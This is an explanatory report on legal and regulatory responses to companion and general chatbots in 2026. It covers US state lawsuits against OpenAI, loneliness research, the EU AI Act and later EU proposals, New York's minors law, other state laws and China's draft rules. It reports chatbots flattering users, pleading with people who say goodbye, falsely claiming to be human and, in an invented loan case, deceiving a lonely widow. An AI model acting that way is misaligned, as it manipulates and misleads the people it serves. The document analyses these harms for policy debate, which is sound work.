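On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated but separate lawsuits against OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), their central claim is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. The states say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others.

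The states are suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose risks it knew about. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders forcing the company to change ChatGPT. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend". Jacob Erickson's argument about advertising includes a similar accusation.

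OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The company conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted rules for the whole industry. Its statement included no evidence that the protections work.

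No court had ruled on the allegations by early December 2026. The experiments make part of the states' account plausible, because they show that chatbots often side with users and that people trust them more for it. They do not show that ChatGPT caused any particular delusion, injury or death. Someone who became delusional after months of chatting might have done so anyway, and the states would need medical records and chat logs to argue otherwise. The states also have not proved that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking. Training on ratings could have produced the same behaviour by accident, although a company that learned of the problem and did not disclose it might still have misled its customers.

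### The Gallup survey and loneliness

The lawsuits describe the worst outcomes, while a Gallup survey published in November 2026 gives a better idea of ordinary use. Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion must have had human friends too. In most countries, people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low.

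People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Respondents answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether AI companions make people lonely or lonely people are more likely to try them.

Loneliness can be more common among people who use AI companions even if the chatbots have not made anyone lonelier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the other 700 use an AI companion. Loneliness is then about twice as common among users (150 of 325, or 46%) as among non-users (150 of 675, or 22%).

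Some evidence suggests that this happens. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that American children say they turn to chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told a chatbot about the pain of perhaps losing her boyfriend and said "it feels like I don't have anyone else to turn to". Other circumstances could also cause both loneliness and the use of AI companions. In the Gallup survey, young people with no trusted adult outside the family were especially likely to lack friendships of any kind. Chatbots could still do harm, and both explanations may be true if lonely people turn to a chatbot that then makes it easier to avoid others.

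### Evidence that companions help

Experiments can separate these explanations, and several have found benefits. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to feel better because they felt heard. In a six-week study, students who used a companion app designed for wellness reported better wellbeing than those not given it. De Freitas, who led the research on goodbyes, also found that AI companions reduce loneliness.

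These results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues' trial, which found no benefit. Relief in the hour after a conversation may not lead to better health a month later, and ordinary adults as a group have less loneliness to relieve than people who seek out a companion. A chatbot may also be a poor substitute when human company is available. In one study, daily texting with another person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion, though the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

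Someone who is awake and upset at three in the morning may have nobody to talk to except a companion chatbot. A ban would take that help away, which is a good reason to look first at how companies design these chatbots.

### Plain goodbyes and breaks

Some of the possible design changes are already law in a few places. The simplest change is for the chatbot to answer a goodbye with a plain goodbye. Flourish did this 200 times out of 200, so it is feasible, and regulators could test for it as the researchers did, by sending an app hundreds of goodbyes. A workable rule might bar the chatbot from asking a question, starting a new topic or appealing to the user to stay once the user has said goodbye. That would cover the promise of "one more thing" without anyone having to judge its tone.

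The rule would need an exception for emergencies, because a suicidal person may also say "goodbye", and a cheerful "take care" would then be a terrible answer. The rule also wouldn't affect most conversations, since people said goodbye in fewer than a quarter of those the researchers examined, and a chatbot could still create suspense ten minutes before the goodbye.

Break reminders may help someone who has lost track of time in a long session, but the attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial developed in conversations of five to ten minutes, so a reminder after an hour would never have appeared. Daily or weekly limits would cover more of this use, but they would also cut off people in distress. A reminder written by the companion could become another emotional appeal if the companion said how much it would miss the user.

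### Crisis referral

A chatbot that recognises signs of suicide or self-harm can direct the user to a helpline or another person. This is the most urgent safeguard, because companion chatbots have often given inadequate or even harmful answers to users in a mental health crisis, according to earlier research cited by De Freitas and colleagues. It works only if the chatbot recognises the crisis, which people may only hint at. Sycophancy is a particular problem here, since the person may want the chatbot to agree that the situation is hopeless.

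Referring users to a helpline does nothing for harm that builds up without a crisis. The man who skipped his sister's wedding will never trigger a helpline message, however often the chatbot tells him he was right. Suggesting that he talk to someone who knows both him and his sister might do more good. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people felt less need to discuss their problem with anyone else after a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot.

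### Taking engagement out of training

A more fundamental change would be to stop rewarding models in training for longer conversations or more frequent visits. Models could still learn to flatter people from approval ratings, so companies would have to change those ratings too.

In the trials, people rated warm chatbots most favourably at the beginning, so ratings from single conversations exaggerate how much users will like them later. Companies could ask users again after a month, or ask whether the advice had turned out well. They could also reward answers that mention the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers often leave out.

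Companies that limit sycophancy might lose fewer customers than they fear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy, and their participants did not want more of it. Warmth did increase, however. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the average rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

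A ban on engagement measures in training would leave a large gap unless it also covered the choice of system prompts. A company could train its model without those measures, then try several prompts and keep whichever one held users longest. Outsiders can't see how a company trains its models or picks its prompts, but they can test the chatbot on several hundred disputes in which other people have already judged the user to be wrong, and see how often it sides with the user anyway.

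## The European Union's AI Act: banned manipulation and mandatory disclosure

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and two of its articles matter most for chatbots. Article 5 has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025, and Article 50 has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI since 2 August 2026. Many of the chatbots in the experiments probably wouldn't break either rule, because users knew they were talking to an AI and each person lost very little.

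### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 contains two bans on harmful influence. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes them as complementary. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty.

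Both bans apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For the first ban, the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The second ban does not require trickery, so an open sales pitch could break it by exploiting a customer's dementia.

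According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time.

### A lonely pensioner and a bad loan

In an invented case, a lender offers older people a free companion chatbot. A 76-year-old widow talks to it every evening about her garden and her late husband. When her boiler breaks, the chatbot falsely tells her that banks turn away people her age and suggests the lender's loan of €8,000 at 29% a year, when her bank would have charged 7%. Over five years she will repay about €15,200 instead of €9,500.

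The false claim about banks is a deceptive technique, and the chat log would prove it. Manipulation would be harder to prove if the chatbot had told no lies and had only mentioned the loan on the evenings when she sounded saddest. An instruction to do this in the system prompt would be strong evidence. But if the lender had trained the chatbot to increase loan sales, the chatbot could have learned the tactic without any instruction. The authority would then have to argue from a pattern across many conversations, and the lender would reply that the tactic was not "purposeful".

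The distorted decision is the hardest part to prove, because nobody can observe what the widow would have done without the chatbot. Her daughter may say that she always went to her bank, while the lender may point to an expensive loan she took years earlier. Comparing groups of customers would give better evidence. If the lender had tried a neutral version of the chatbot on some customers, its records might show how many more people signed up with the persuasive version.

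The loan costs her an extra €5,700, which is more than five months' income for someone with a pension of €1,100 a month, though a wealthier widow might hardly notice it. The authority must also connect the harm to the distortion. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a plausible or reasonably likely causal link is enough, so the authority need not rule out every other reason for her money troubles. The first ban also covers harm to a group, but it is unclear whether 10,000 losses of €50 would add up to significant harm.

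The second ban would not require the authority to prove deception, but its list of vulnerabilities includes the widow's age and not her loneliness. If the chatbot worked equally well on lonely people of 30, the lender could argue that it had exploited her grief and not her age. Evidence that the lender had aimed the product at people over 70, or that the chatbot took advantage of her failing memory, would weaken that argument.

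### The harm threshold

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, many forms of influence are not prohibited. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, including AI companions designed to increase user engagement without manipulative or deceptive practices. The guidelines also do not treat adverts that use AI to match people's preferences as inherently manipulative.

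Critics object that the threshold leaves most of the manipulation that researchers have measured outside the ban. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" manipulates people, but it kept each participant for only a minute or so. Readers who used the shopping chatbots that hid their purpose still got a good e-book. Neither loss looks significant for one person, however much the company gains from millions of users.

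The main reply is that a ban with such heavy penalties should be narrow, and that consumer law deals with lesser cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, from 2005, forbids traders to distort consumers' decisions by misleading or pressuring them, and does not require significant harm. The false information about banks in the widow's case would clearly breach it. EU credit law also requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay.

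This reply depends on enforcement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, says that existing consumer law often does prohibit deceptive design but has not stopped it from spreading. Regulators have had to establish unfairness through a complex legal assessment each time. They also rarely see what a chatbot tells someone in private.

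### Reading emotions from faces and voices

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*. Article 50 requires the operator to tell people when such a system is analysing them, unless the law permits its use to detect or investigate crime.

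A bank therefore can't use software to judge its call-centre staff's moods from their voices, but it may use the same software on customers who call if it tells them it is doing so.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The meaning of typed words is not biometric data, so these rules would not apply if the widow's chatbot inferred from what she wrote that she was sad.

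### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know, by the start of an interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

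The disclosure duty covers text chatbots, voice assistants, companions and social media bots, including those whose makers give the software away. It does not cover simple automatic replies that follow fixed rules, so it probably would not cover the scripted chatbot ELIZA.

A chatbot can comply by opening with a statement that it is an AI, or by showing a clear label. The guidelines reject several weaker methods when a company uses them alone:

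- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- an invisible watermark
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general notice that a website's services use AI
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs"

One prominent notice will usually be enough. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier situations, such as conversations with children or elderly people, advice on money, law or health, and companion chatbots that people may become attached to. The widow's chatbot fits several of these descriptions. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it.

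The property chatbot Brenda, which told American customers "I'm real!", would break this rule in Europe even though staff supervised its chats. The guidelines exempt AI-written replies only if a person who is the customer's main contact properly reviews and sends them, not if a person merely could intervene.

AI agents that book, buy or negotiate for someone have to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. This is more useful to the person dealing with the agent than knowing only that it is AI. A shopkeeper, for example, can then tell whether the agent represents a customer or a rival company.

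### When a chatbot may stay silent

A provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission interprets this exception as applying only when there is almost no doubt. Professional programmers using a coding assistant don't need a notice, nor do players of a single-player video game. Users of a helpdesk chatbot do, because they may think they are writing to an employee. If the general public can use a system, its audience includes children and people with cognitive disabilities, so the provider can't rely on what a typical adult would notice.

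The other exception is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The guidelines give the example of an AI undercover agent, so police could have a chatbot pose as a person and talk to a suspect if a law permitted it and included safeguards for other people's rights. The exception removes only the duty to disclose the AI, so the ordinary rules on evidence still apply. A chatbot that the public can use to report crimes must still disclose that it is an AI.

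The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research from all of its rules. In the Commission's example, researchers testing whether people can tell a synthetic voice from a human one don't have to tell participants which is which. The exemption might have covered the University of Zurich's covert accounts on Reddit, had the experiment taken place in the EU. Research ethics and data protection law would still have applied, but a general duty to disclose bots would not necessarily have protected the people who argued with a bot posing as a rape survivor.

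### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks one of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. For breaches of Article 50, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher amount applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, are mainly responsible for enforcement. Several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing theirs. No fine under either article appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Article 50 duty was only four months old by then, so the lack of public fines under it means little. The bans had been in force for 22 months, so the lack of fines under them is more informative, but it can't show whether companies are obeying or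 regulators are struggling to find and prove violations.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted before Article 50 took effect that chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act. Critics add that the main obligation, to tell users they are talking to an AI, does little good. People in the London trial knew they were talking to an AI and still gave it their personal details. In the e-book experiment, most of the persuasive effect remained even with a "Sponsored" label, which is more specific than an AI notice.

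The Commission's more modest stated aim is for a notice to help people decide how far to trust what they read and avoid relying on it too much. A notice should work best when people are deceived about who is speaking, as with Brenda or a fake survivor on a forum, because it corrects the false belief on which their trust depends. The guidelines also state that a notice doesn't make a system lawful, so the widow's lender could not defend the loan by showing that its chatbot had introduced itself as an AI.

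Companies complain about costs too. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, warned when the guidelines were still a draft that smaller companies without lawyers would struggle to apply abstract ideas such as the "average consumer" to their products. The exception does raise this difficulty, but a company can avoid it by always showing a notice, which costs very little. Reminders are harder to get right because too few won't clear up a person's confusion, but people stop noticing a message they see too often, which the Commission calls "banner blindness".

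### The postponed rules on hiring, credit and public services

The Act's more expensive requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or decides who qualifies for essential public benefits. Makers of these systems will have to examine their data for bias, keep records, and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Employers, lenders and public bodies will have to tell people when they use such a system to help make decisions about them.

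These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. After companies complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready, the EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028.

The delay helps companies that could not have complied in time, but applicants lose 16 months of protection. If an AI interviewer misheard a deaf applicant, the applicant could not yet rely on the Act to require that the maker test for such errors. EU discrimination law still applies, as US discrimination law does to leasing chatbots, but it mostly helps people after they have been harmed and found out.

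The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap. It restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects, and usually lets the person ask for human review. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever score the software gives.

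### Italy's action against Replika

The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot also came under the GDPR. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million.

The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data by the time of the order, and that its privacy notice was inadequate. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no way to check users' ages, and the authority found faults in the age checks Luka added later. The authority also opened a second investigation, into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. It is unclear whether the company has paid or challenged the fine, or how the second investigation ended.

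The authority only had to examine what Luka did with personal data and what it told people. It did not have to prove that Replika had changed anyone's decisions or caused significant harm, which makes data protection cases much easier to bring than cases under Article 5. An order to stop processing data can also shut a chatbot down at once.

But a company can fix these violations without changing how its chatbot behaves. Luka could state a legal basis, rewrite its privacy notice and check users' ages properly, and Replika could still plead with users to stay when they say goodbye.

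### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would deal with such pleas more directly. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

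Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the existing ban on such interfaces covers only online platforms, while this one would cover every business with a website or app. The proposed ban would not require proof of significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for violations that affect much of the EU.

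Two definitions in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would help people like the widow. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that vulnerability could result from personal circumstances, not just from belonging to a category such as the elderly. The proposal refers to misfortunes "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which could include a recent bereavement, though perhaps not ordinary loneliness. Continuing to use a service would also count as a commercial decision, so a companion app that manipulates people into staying could break the law even if they bought nothing.

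Article 17 covers addictive features, which according to Domínguez de Olazábal include autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on a leaked draft, describes these interactions as AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people engaged. In most cases, companies would only have to let users switch such features off.

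The Commission considered having the features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt companies' business and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, which give people a choice but require effort from them. Among those in the public consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred features that users would have to turn on.

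A switch also suits autoplay better than a chatbot. Autoplay is either on or off, but a companion's warmth runs through everything it writes, and users may not realise that a plea to stay is a feature they can turn off. A ban would be simpler for them. The proposal does blacklist ten deceptive practices, including repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. That might cover a chatbot that keeps pleading after a user says goodbye, but probably not one that says "one more thing" once. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, an article from the Brussels think tank EPC, argued for going further and banning companions funded by adverts that reward addiction.

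### The KIDS Act and chatbots that remember

The Commission has proposed stricter rules for minors. Its KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026 and also not yet law, would cover companions and general-purpose chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) sees this as a shift from regulating what a chatbot tells children to regulating how it relates to them, and notes that the AI Act was not designed with such relationships in mind.

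His example is a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over months they may lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. Providers would have to assess this risk before releasing a product, which is difficult when the harm appears slowly. A short test would have missed most of the sadness that built up in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

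The proposal would also stop these chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default. This would limit both the attachment and the private information that a company could misuse. The proposal allows memory where safety requires it, because a chatbot without memory could not take into account that a child had talked about suicide the night before. To use that exception, the company would have to keep at least some of the most sensitive conversations.

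## Rules for companion chatbots in New York, other US states and China

The EU's proposals on chatbots that simulate relationships are not yet law, but New York has enacted a law that covers many of the same practices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It will forbid chatbots to flatter minors, claim to have feelings or use what a child told them the day before. By September, twelve states had passed milder laws on companion chatbots, and China has drafted rules that would also protect adults.

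At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. The boy had told a chatbot, but not his parents, about his plans, and Hochul said the chatbot had encouraged him, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The bill sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, a date Bot Mutiny could not reconcile with the bill. The start date might still change, because New York governors can use chapter amendments to have a bill altered after they sign it.

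### Which chatbots New York covers

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers much more than AI companions. The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the system has no personality and nobody markets it as a friend. ChatGPT and Gemini therefore seem to be covered along with Replika, though no court or regulator has confirmed this.

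The law exempts chatbots that businesses use internally. It also exempts those offered solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if they can't respond on other topics. A furniture shop's chatbot that discusses only furniture is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it will also help with history homework. A general tutoring chatbot probably doesn't qualify either, because students can ask it about anything.

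The duties apply to the operator, which the law defines as whoever provides the chatbot to the user. A business that offers a chatbot under its own name is therefore responsible for compliance, even if the chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI.

### The twelve banned features

The examples in this table are invented.

| What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was sad when you logged off." |
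| Claim or imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your coach, I expect you here tomorrow." |
| Present a reply as its own opinion or make an emotional appeal, even if asked | "Personally, I loved that film." |
| Flatter the user | "You're the smartest person I've ever talked to." |
| Bring up the user's emotions unprompted | "You seem lonely tonight. Are you?" |
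| Use health or personal details learned more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session | "Are your parents still fighting?" |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | "There is a real mind in here." |
| Use other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, once the attorney general lists them | None listed by the end of October |
| Promote or help with suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
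| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Let's keep this between us." |
| Put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety rules | Continuing a role-play after the user mentions self-harm |
| Produce, describe or help with sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | – |

Almost nobody defends the last four, but many designers consider some of the others good service. A chatbot that played Cleopatra for a history class would appear to break the first rule, because it covers fictional characters as well as real people.

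The rule on earlier conversations may be the most awkward. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. New York's rule has no exception for safety, unlike the EU's proposed KIDS Act.

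The law restricts how a chatbot uses sensitive information about a minor's health in its features. A company could still store the conversation, and the police or an opponent in a lawsuit could still ask for it. Hochul overstated the law when she said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep such information.

### Two replies to a student's essay

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to comment on an essay about the First World War. It could reply, "Your second paragraph explains the alliances clearly. Add a source for the troop numbers," or "This is a brilliant essay, and you have a real gift for history. Add a source for the troop numbers." Both replies give the same advice, but the first looks like feedback and the second looks like flattery.

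The law doesn't define flattery, which usually means excessive or insincere praise. Whether praise is excessive depends on the essay. "Brilliant" may be fair if the essay is the best in the school. But if its paragraph on alliances is muddled, the modest first reply is the flattering one, because it praises something the student got wrong. Sincerity can't be used as a test, because nobody can establish whether a chatbot means what it writes.

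An inspector could learn more by sending the chatbot a hundred good essays and a hundred bad ones. If it called nearly all of them brilliant, its praise would not depend on the quality of the essays. But the law covers what a chatbot does "at any point" during an interaction, so a company whose chatbot passed this test might still break the law with one excessively flattering reply.

The Future of Privacy Forum gives a harder example, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it answers, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be the encouragement a frightened child needs, or flattery. It also suggests that the chatbot has feelings.

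According to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), an earlier draft was easier to apply because it banned flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. That wording would have missed most of the harm researchers have measured, such as agreeable advice that makes people less willing to apologise after a quarrel. The final wording covers that harm but gives companies a reason to remove all praise, including praise that helps a discouraged student continue.

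### Users whose age the company has not checked

The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. That definition alone would reward companies for not asking users' ages, so the law also requires operators to use an approved method to determine that a user is not a minor before offering the banned features. Anyone who skips the check, including an adult, gets the children's version.

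Until the attorney general issues rules, a company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without a government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company. The company must use the information only for the check and delete it immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

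Some teenagers will get past the age checks. A company that used an approved method and had no actual knowledge that the user was 16 would apparently not have broken the law.

### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation and a court order to stop. A court can also order the company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. If the algorithm were a large language model, destroying it could cost the company far more than a fine.

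The law doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $25,000 if the whole feature counts as one violation, but $25 million if each of 1,000 flattering replies counts separately.

An earlier version of the bill would have let users sue for punitive damages. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) that this created "unquantifiable litigation risk". The final version has no such right, so families will depend on the attorney general or on older kinds of legal claim. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are already suing OpenAI over what they say ChatGPT told him.

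### What twelve states require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The New York law counted here is an older one that has been in force since November 2025, and S9051B leaves it in place.

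| Duty | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI | All 12 | Some require one notice and others repeated ones. Washington's chatbots may not claim to be human to anyone, while several other states forbid this only with minors. |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island | Most require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for continued use. Connecticut bans offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms. |
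| Respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | All 12 | All require referral to crisis services. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for repeated or severe signs. |
| Not pose as a licensed professional | Several | Most of these rules concern mental health. Colorado's also covers dietitians and lawyers, among others. |

Most of these laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Five are broader and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All but Hawaii's have exemptions for chatbots for business or other narrow purposes.

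New York's older law mainly requires a notice and a helpline message, which cost little to provide and don't change the rest of the conversation. According to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it requires a reminder every three hours in a continuing conversation, so someone who chats for a few minutes a day would never see one. The new law covers design features that make people attached to a chatbot, but only for minors.

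### California's risk assessments and audits

California has also passed two laws. Under the older one, SB 243, companies must respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, tell minors that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

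Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second, SB 1119, in September 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that companies will have to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. CalMatters' *SB 1119* summarises a version of the bill that required companies, from July 2027, to complete the assessment before releasing any new or substantially changed companion chatbot.

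If a chatbot once told a 12-year-old that it was her best friend, New York could treat this as a violation, while California would generally ask whether the company had taken "reasonable measures" to prevent it. California's approach is fairer to a careful company, because nobody can guarantee every answer a language model writes. An auditor may also be able to find out whether a company trained its chatbot to keep children talking, which outsiders can't see. But a company with thorough paperwork could still have a chatbot that makes children dependent on it. New York's attorney general can start from what the chatbot wrote to a child.

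### Where federal law stands

Congress had passed no law on companion chatbots when Hochul signed New York's. A House committee approved a package, the KIDS Act (unrelated to the EU proposal of the same name), which would set a federal standard for minors. It would require disclosure, mental health safeguards and a break after three hours of uninterrupted use, according to Zweifel-Keegan. EPIC reports that a Senate committee had also advanced a Youth AI Privacy Act by early August.

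States have continued to regulate AI even though President Trump has warned them not to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year.

### China's draft measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The measures were still a draft at the end of February 2026. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. They do not cover companies' internal systems, research or products available only abroad.

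The draft's rules on dependence go further than any of the American laws. Companies could not design a service to replace human contact or make users dependent. They would have to watch for signs of addiction, step in when they found them, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. They also could not stop people from leaving, so a companion that responded to a goodbye by pretending to grab the user's arm would probably break the rules. If a user appeared to be at risk of self-harm, a human employee would in some cases have to take over the conversation.

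The draft bans emotional manipulation that harms users, including "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it doesn't require the harm to be significant, so it might cover a companion chatbot that pressured a lonely user to buy virtual gifts. Companies would need users' explicit consent before training models on their conversations.

The same document also forbids content that the authorities consider harmful to national interests or social order, and requires training data to reflect "core socialist values" and traditional Chinese culture. A companion chatbot might therefore have to change the subject when a user complains about the government.

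These controls make the protective rules riskier for users. A company has to analyse private conversations continuously to detect that someone is becoming dependent or desperate, and the government could use the same software to look for dissent. New York's law reduces this danger by barring chatbots from bringing up a minor's emotions, but this may also make them slower to detect that a child is in trouble.

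### The free-speech objection

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording of New York's law raises First Amendment concerns and could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools. The rule on opinions is easy to challenge, because it restricts how a chatbot may answer a 17-year-old who asks which of two poems is better. Vague wording makes this worse, because a company that can't tell what the law forbids will remove more than it has to. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

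Supporters can reply that the rule leaves every viewpoint available, since the chatbot can still make the case for each poem as long as it doesn't pretend to have a favourite. A chatbot that tells a child it has feelings is making a false statement about a product, and governments have long regulated such statements. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

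That reply works well for simulated feelings and claims to be human, but less well for flattery, which can be true. New York also defines most of its "features" by what the chatbot writes, so a court may not accept that its rules are design rules. If a court strikes down one clause of the law, the others remain. EPIC and its allies say they drafted their model law to withstand constitutional challenges, with recent industry lawsuits in mind.

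### Age checks as surveillance

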